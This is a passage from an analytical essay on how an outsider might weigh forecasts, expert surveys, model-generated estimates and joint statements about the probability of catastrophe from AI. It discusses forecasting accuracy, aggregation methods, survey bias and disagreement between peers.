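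Forecasters who did well on another measure did give lower estimates. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, and the top fifth of experts 0.24%, both far below the medians for their whole groups. But that top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. Skill at predicting the views of people one knows is weak evidence about extinction, especially since forecasters who were more accurate about real events did not tend to give lower estimates.

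The answer also depends on who counts as a top forecaster. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that the group Samotsvety, the site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done very well in Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that three cases are weak evidence.

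### AI progress and the forecasts up to late 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament questions resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. Todd has reason to welcome evidence of fast progress, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. But he also scores his own forecasts, and most of the ones he got wrong predicted slower progress than occurred.

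| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, who was more optimistic than most: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, again above the average: 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours | reached in April 2026 |
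| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

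"Almost everyone" is too strong for some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but it was too low by about 13 percentage points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on a cybersecurity benchmark. The survey's respondents were close on FrontierMath, which Todd and most of the panel misjudged, so accuracy depends a lot on which forecasters are asked. Still, the notable forecasting errors reported in both reviews were mostly in the same direction.

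The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, was about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof by computer, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

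A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers thought an early solution impossible. If someone's median is 30 years away and the chance is the same every year, they give a solution within two years a probability of

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

Events with a 4.5% chance do sometimes happen, but other forecasters also gave AI low odds of solving a Millennium problem. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports a higher median forecast, a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

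### From capabilities to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who were too cautious about AI's abilities are also too cautious about doom. The estimates consist of two parts, however, and the results so far test only one of them:

P(doom) = P(very capable AI) × P(doom if AI is very capable)

Suppose two people each think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. One thinks it would carry a 20% risk of extinction and the other 2%, so their estimates of doom are 10% and 1%. If fast progress persuades both to raise the chance of arrival to 80%, their estimates become 16% and 1.6%. Both underestimated progress equally, and one estimate is still ten times the other.

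The tournament's participants behaved much like this. In a survey afterwards, some of them estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares these answers with the same people's original estimates for extinction by AI. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even if the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070, correcting that mistake would raise their median only to 1%, a sixth of the experts'. The follow-up questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

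The institute's later project with 22 worried and sceptical participants found even less disagreement about capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, the worried group gave an 88% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%.

Such people differ mostly in how they expect society to respond. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. Karger thinks superforecasters expected companies and governments to adopt new abilities gradually and under regulation. He also points out that economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth, even though they have the data. Todd's review gives a small example of how AI's abilities can improve without much economic effect. Most forecasters underestimated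 what AI would be able to do by late 2026, but they correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment.

Faster progress can still affect the second part of the estimate, the risk on arrival. If AI improves more quickly than governments and safety researchers expected, they have less time to prepare, and a forecaster who was counting on that time should raise this part too. How much to raise it depends on how institutions would act under pressure, and scores on mathematics benchmarks don't show which forecasters are good at judging that.

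### Failed predictions of doom

People who doubt high estimates often point to a different record, the many predicted catastrophes that never happened. Robins at first cut his own p(doom) by a quarter because of them. Some of these predictions came from scientists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer.

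The more confident a prediction was, the more its failure counts against the person who made it. If 20 people each warn of a different catastrophe and give it a 10% chance, and all of them are right about the odds, the chance that none of the catastrophes happens is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they each say 50%, that chance falls to about one in a million. A long run of false alarms is therefore strong evidence against near-certain predictions, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, and much weaker evidence against an estimate like Hubinger's.

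One reply to people who cite failed predictions of disaster is that a track record belongs to a person or a method. Ehrlich was wrong about food and population, and Hubinger doesn't use Ehrlich's reasoning. So the old failures don't refute a new warning, but they still matter to an outsider. If intelligent people have often been sincerely convinced of disasters that didn't happen, a new sincere warning is weaker evidence of danger.

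Confident reassurances have also been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and 12 years later the United States used atomic bombs. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, who also rejects the extinction warnings, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If failed prophecies of doom count against Hubinger, this mistake has to count against Marcus, but both should count only a little, because neither record is about extinction by AI.

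The tournament's teams also used track records to support opposite conclusions. Some argued that advanced AI was far off because people had wrongly predicted its arrival before, while others argued that it was close because recent progress had beaten the forecasts.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they can build up a track record much faster than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them against superforecasters. Some of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest, called market questions, come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events.

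In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems could no longer be distinguished from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

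Superforecasters last answered in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores statistically for difficulty to compare them. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written a few months before the announcement, quotes a forecaster who pointed out that so many AI entries are tested that one will eventually beat the benchmark by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a commercial reason to find fault, but these objections are sound. Its reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, adds that some market questions are hardly matters of judgement, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

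Forecasting systems can also see the market price for some questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than that price and that none was reliably better. One model's forecasts had a 0.994 match with the prices it had seen. There is no well-informed market price to copy for a question about doom.

Other evidence suggests that AI forecasters do match the best people, or nearly do. In July, Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) calculated from another set of results that the best people were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months. By November he thought AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

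### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started using AI systems to forecast catastrophe itself. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), its Automated AI Risk Outlook combines forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of the four. The process runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

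On 10 September the results for a global catastrophe were as follows.

| Deadline | Directly caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

If the yearly risk is constant within each period, the AI column implies roughly 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% a year from then until 2050, and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century. The models therefore put the highest yearly risk in the 2030s and 2040s. They disagree about how large the risk is, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The median of 6% doesn't show this spread, and it is hard to see how benchmark scores could show which model is right.

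In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of the same kind of event by 2100, and its AI experts gave 12%. The models' 12.3% is close to the experts' figure and nearly six times the superforecasters', even though the main reason to trust AI forecasts is that they match superforecasters on short-run questions. The models' estimate came after four more years of rapid progress, and the superforecasters might give a higher figure today. But the institute's 2026 expert panel gave only 5%, so the date alone doesn't explain the difference.

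The institute also chose the four models for their scores on an index of general ability, not for their forecasting ability. The systems that lead ForecastBench usually have specialised software built around a model. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind these systems.

A high benchmark score is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports r when the true chance is p loses (p − r)² on average, compared with reporting p. Someone who says 40% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01. Someone who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.47% loses only 0.000014, about 700 times less, even though the true chance is nearly five times their figure. A forecaster could therefore rank at the top of ForecastBench without being able to tell a 1-in-200 chance from a 1-in-1,000 chance. Karger told Rodriguez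 and Harris that most research on good forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%.

AI progress is also hard to forecast. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere have underestimated its progress every year, and AI forecasters have made the same mistake as people. The Outlook's estimates depend on such forecasts. When it asks the models how the risk by 2030 would change if AI improved faster than they expect, they raise it by a factor of 1.42 on average, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is a conditional forecast, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The specialists he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best people. To measure this, the institute is having AI systems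 forecast a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point with a single change.

The models' forecasts may also not be independent of the experts' forecasts. The models' training text includes decades of argument about AI risk, and their web searches can turn up the estimates of Hubinger, Amodei and the tournament's experts. If a model gives 12% because its training text or search results say that experts give 12%, an outsider who adds its forecast to theirs is counting the same opinion twice.

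## What agreement and disagreement among experts show

No forecasting record shows whose p(doom) an outsider should adopt, so the outsider could ask many experts and use the answer they agree on. Crowds often forecast well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But the combined forecast depends on who is in the crowd and how their answers are combined, and averaging can't remove a mistake that most members share.

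### Estimates from five groups

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In 2023 the institute also brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to see whether they could settle their differences. The last group in the table attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

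| Who answered | Date | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a global catastrophe (over 10% of people die) | 2050 | 2% |
| The same experts | May–June 2026 | the same | 2100 | 5% |
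| 59 AI safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 11 concerned participants, at the end of the project | May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, at the end of the project | May 2023 | the same | 2100 | 0.12% |

The two 5% figures describe different events, so they don't show that the panel and the researchers agree. The panel's event requires hundreds of millions of deaths, but humanity could still control its future afterward. The researchers' event could happen without any deaths if people permanently lost control. The safety leaders' question doesn't mention AI, although most of them probably had AI in mind.

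AI Impacts also got a median of 5% in 2016. Researchers may hold a stable view, or 5% may be a convenient way to say "unlikely but not negligible". Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median risk did not change. It might have been expected to rise, since people who expected the danger sooner might also have expected less time to prepare for it. However, the two samples aren't identical, because the 2023 survey drew on more conferences.

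Superforecasters have usually given lower probabilities of extinction than experts have, but on the 2026 panel they gave a slightly higher probability of a serious accident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

### Who answers a survey

The safety leaders' 25% shows what one community believes. People who think the risk is tiny seldom spend their careers trying to reduce it, and the 59 answers come only from attendees who agreed to make them public. Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

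Grace's team tries to reach researchers whatever their views. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in any of six leading AI venues. It offered most of them $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but the analysis would predict around 10% for a mailing list this long.

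Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its questions and its links to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. One form of this worry is that people who fear AI were keener to take part. Grace's best reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey because they fear AI. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. And 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so hardly anyone left when the questions turned to extinction.

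This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who delete the invitation because they find all speculation about future AI silly, since someone who has thought little about the subject but agrees to spend 15 minutes on it may differ from a colleague who wouldn't. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Two of the 12 who did so wanted to prevent effects they expected the research to have, including support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

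A simple calculation shows how much the missing answers could matter. About half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If q is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted is

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × q

If 40% of the researchers who didn't reply would give 5% or more, then 41.5% of all researchers would, and the true median is below 5%. If only 20% of those who didn't reply would, the share among all researchers is still about a quarter. So a modest difference between those who replied and those who didn't could change the median, but only a huge one would make concern rare among researchers. The survey is much better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than it is for any exact median.

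A larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, seems at first to contradict it (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that most respondents did not name existential threat when the survey team asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Grace objects that only 4% of the people contacted responded, against 15% for AI Impacts, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

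The results are compatible even if both samples are perfect. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is almost certain to flood the internet with false information might name the false information as the bigger worry. Asking people what worries them most shows how they rank their worries, but not how large any of the risks is. A researcher can also be optimistic and still see a serious risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

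### How to combine estimates

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23% and their median is 5%. To take the geometric mean of odds instead, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the five together and take the fifth root. This gives odds of about 0.065 to 1, or a probability of about 6%.

The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. The highest estimate affects it heavily, and here the 90% alone supplies 18 of the 23 points. The median suits someone who suspects the extreme answers are careless or insincere, because it stays the same however extreme they are. The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as about as important as a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. That fits Bayes' rule, in which evidence multiplies odds, but it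 makes the result sensitive to answers very close to 0% or 100%.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| the lowest becomes 0.0001% | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |
| the highest becomes 99.99% | 25% | 5% | 21% |

Few people can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million, but with this method the difference would cut the group's estimate by almost three-quarters. A single answer of 0% would reduce the estimate to zero. The AI Impacts answers include both 0% and 100%, so anyone applying the method to them would first have to change some of them.

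The choice of summary figure matters for real surveys too. The AI Impacts respondents' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least 10%. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's later analysis of the data, which has open code so that readers can try other ways of analysing the answers.

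All three methods are also limited because they never give a result above the highest individual estimate. Suppose two experts both started at 1%, and each then found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11, so that both now say 10%. All three methods give 10%, which is correct if the experts found the same evidence. But if their evidence was independent, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds by 121 and arrive at 55%. The published figures are the same in both cases, so a reader has to know how the experts arrived at them to combine them properly.

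### How many independent opinions there are

Averaging works because individual errors cancel out. If one person guesses too high and another too low for unrelated reasons, the average is closer to the truth than either is likely to be. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, the group's average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

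n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges (2,778 / 834.1). More respondents would hardly help, because at that correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 respondents would be equivalent to about ten independent judges.

The 0.3 is only an assumption. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require comparing many forecasts of this kind with outcomes. The correlation that matters is between people's errors, so agreement alone is not a problem. A hundred meteorologists may agree about tomorrow's storm because they all read the same accurate satellite data.

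A large survey can still measure researchers' average opinion quite precisely. The mean of 16.2% comes from 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so its sampling error is only about 1.2 points either way. This sampling error doesn't include errors the respondents have in common, which shift all the answers together and don't add to the spread. If shared errors account for 30% of the variation in people's errors, their typical size is 23 × √(0.3/0.7), or about 15 points, so the average opinion could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

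Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. This agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of expert opinion. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

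More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple copying doesn't obviously explain. Kauk considers whether more capable models understand their own abilities better, but the data can't confirm this. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher on average. Researchers could test for copying by keeping published estimates out of a model's training text and seeing whether its answer changes.

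People also copy figures, usually for sensible reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, needs a probability of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. It uses 75%, from the AI Futures Project, and for comparison 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same two figures from the same sources. Both papers are open about the borrowing, but someone who collected only the figures might think several studies had arrived at 75% independently. The choice of figure also affects the conclusions. In the competition model, the difference in risk between racing and coordinating is 69 percentage points with the 75% figure and 21 with the 25% figure.

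Experts may also defer to each other before anyone surveys them. Suppose one researcher studies the question for years and settles on 10%. Nine colleagues would each say 1% on their own evidence, but they respect the first researcher and report the average of the two figures, 5.5%. A survey of all ten then has a median of 5.5%. Each of the nine may be acting reasonably, but the first researcher's opinion has influenced every answer, so the survey has not collected ten independent opinions. Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking people both what they would estimate on their own evidence and what they believe after taking others' views into account. Even the first estimate would not be fully independent in a field where everybody has read the same few authors.

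### Correcting a shared error

Todd's review found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers allow a rough estimate of how much this shared error matters for risk, because the panel also gave probabilities of a global catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

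| Global catastrophe caused by AI, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

As an illustration only, suppose that these are the only two possibilities and that one person holds both of the figures for 2100. If w is the probability of rapid progress, that person's overall estimate is

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%

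If w, the probability of rapid progress, is 37.5%, the estimate matches the panel's actual 5%. If the person comes to expect faster progress and raises w to 80%, the estimate rises to 8.4%. Complete certainty of rapid progress would bring it to 10%, so on these assumptions, correcting the capability forecast can at most double the estimate.

The calculation is crude because the real future may fall between the scenarios, and because the medians come from different people and may not be consistent with each other. Faster progress than expected could also raise the 10% figure. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

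### What a signature means

Joint statements are the most visible form of agreement, but they give less information about probability than surveys do. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the many leading experts who signed it should be taken seriously. That is reasonable, but the statement gives no probability. A researcher with a p(doom) of 0.5% could sign it as sincerely as one with 50%, because a 0.5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 40 million lives.

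*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is even less like a forecast. It describes a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and it calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, rightly describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, and people can want such tools without expecting to need them.

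The signatories' comments show how much their reasons vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compares AI with electricity and wants society to be deliberate about introducing AI. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentions the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity. All three signed the same text, but only Gao's comment suggests a high p(doom).

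Successive statements can also come from some of the same people. In September 2026, 22 researchers warned in a joint paper that self-improving AI could escape human control and, in the most extreme case, cause human extinction. According to 정 (2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*), they included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta. Pachocki, Clark and Song had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier. Their repeated warnings show that they still hold the view, but an outsider who adds up the names on both lists will count them twice.

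In the days after Coxon resigned, Zeteo collected warnings from nine AI experts and said Coxon's post had prompted several of them. The experts may well have held these views for years. If so, the post affected only when they spoke, and the burst of warnings isn't a sign that the evidence became more worrying that week.

We can't infer people's p(doom) from their support for a policy either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone might support a slowdown at a p(doom) of 1% because they think it would do little harm, or oppose one at 10% because they expect AI to cure most diseases. Others may want a slowdown because of jobs or surveillance.

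### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Agreement among experts is often less informative than it looks, but disagreement might be more informative if the two sides can find out why they differ. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question work together to find the source of their dispute. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covers 22 people who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

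| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard during the project. Since the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, we can infer little about experts in general from the size of the gap. But the project does show that dozens of hours of serious discussion may not close such a gap.

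The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to engage or understand one another, partly because each could summarise the other's case well. But a reader who commented on the results pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the claim that opened the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is important because listing the steps that survival requires tends to raise estimates of doom.

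The two groups also wanted to see different evidence. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were mostly about whether alignment research succeeds, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that demonstrably seek power. New results on alignment might therefore change the concerned group's estimates but not the sceptics'. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable, but it suggests that the 11 estimates in each group are not fully independent.

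The two sides' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The 30% and 40% in the table cover a much broader event than the figures for 2100: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low human well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both. Their median date for AI to take over from humans as the main force in the world is 405 years later than the concerned group's, which suggests that timing explains much of the gap between the sceptics' two estimates.

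According to the institute, some of the dispute goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Another commenter replied that this last difference may come from the position itself rather than from the people defending it, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. A third thought that any argument unable to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. That record gives the point some weight, but the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the experts either, and by the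 same standard that should count against the sceptics' arguments.

### Whether equals should move towards each other

Philosophers differ on what two epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, should do when they disagree. According to the equal weight view, which Elga defends, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race, and each sees a different horse win. Before the race, neither had reason to think they would be the one who was right if they disagreed, and the disagreement itself gives them no new reason to think so.

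On the steadfast view, a person may keep their opinion despite disagreement. If a sceptic has correctly judged that the evidence supports 0.1%, it seems odd that they should move to a worse estimate because someone else made a mistake. But the other person can reason in the same way, and assessing the evidence correctly feels the same as assessing it wrongly. The steadfast view may describe what the person who is right is entitled to believe, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether they are right.

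The equal weight view is hard to apply to p(doom) in practice because "halfway" between two estimates has no single meaning. The mean of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.8%. Someone following the view could therefore arrive at either figure, and the two differ by a factor of seven.

A more basic difficulty is deciding who counts as a peer. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Ann can't set all of those aside and still have a neutral opinion of Beth's judgement, so she doesn't have to regard Beth as a peer on abortion. The 22 participants were in a similar position, since they also disagreed about how fast the world changes, how much to trust theory, and whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals. Each side could conclude that the other was worse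 at thinking about the future.

That conclusion suits both sides, and they had better grounds for comparing themselves than their opinions on AI. The superforecasters could point to their measured accuracy, and the experts to their knowledge of the subject. Neither qualification has been shown to carry over to predicting extinction, so both groups have some reason to doubt themselves. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities and reason by Bayes' rule can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The participants knew each other's figures and still disagreed, so they must have had different starting points or not have been reasoning by Bayes' rule. In either case, evidence that one side kept from the other would not explain the gap.

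An outsider has no estimate to defend and only has to decide how much to trust each group. With a trust of w in the concerned group and the rest in the sceptics, the mean is

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

If an outsider averages the two sides' probabilities, weighted by confidence in each, 90% confidence in the sceptics gives 2.1% and 90% confidence in the other side gives 18%. To get below 1% this way, the outsider would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are the better guide. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale instead would give about 0.2% for 90% confidence in the sceptics, so the choice of method can change the estimate tenfold even after the outsider has decided whom to trust and how much.

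## Which decisions the estimates can support

An outsider who averages the experts' estimates can arrive at 0.2% or 18%, depending on which experts they trust and how they average. A government in that position still has to decide whether to license AI developers, pay for safety research or ban the most powerful systems. For some of these decisions, the best choice is the same at 0.2% and at 18%, so the dispute over the number hardly matters.

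### Justifying a costly law

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the estimates to justify government policy. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they think companies and other private decision-makers may find it helpful. A researcher who leaves a laboratory because of a p(doom) of 10% doesn't have to justify that decision to the public. But a government that limits what people may do has to justify the limits to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so with a contested belief that a reasonable citizen could reject.

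Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from open models would bear most of the burden. If an official told them the restriction was necessary because of a 10% risk, they would ask where the 10% came from, and only the forecaster could answer.

The evidence for any published p(doom) is weak enough that a reasonable person can reject it. But the principle about freedom is hard to apply here, because companies that build powerful AI may be putting everyone else at risk without asking them. A citizen who believes the 10% estimate can object that leaving the companies alone also depends on the contested belief that the risk is small. The principle is a good reason to demand more justification for more burdensome laws, but it helps less when passing a law and not passing one both expose people to something they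 could reasonably refuse.

### Decisions that assume a probability

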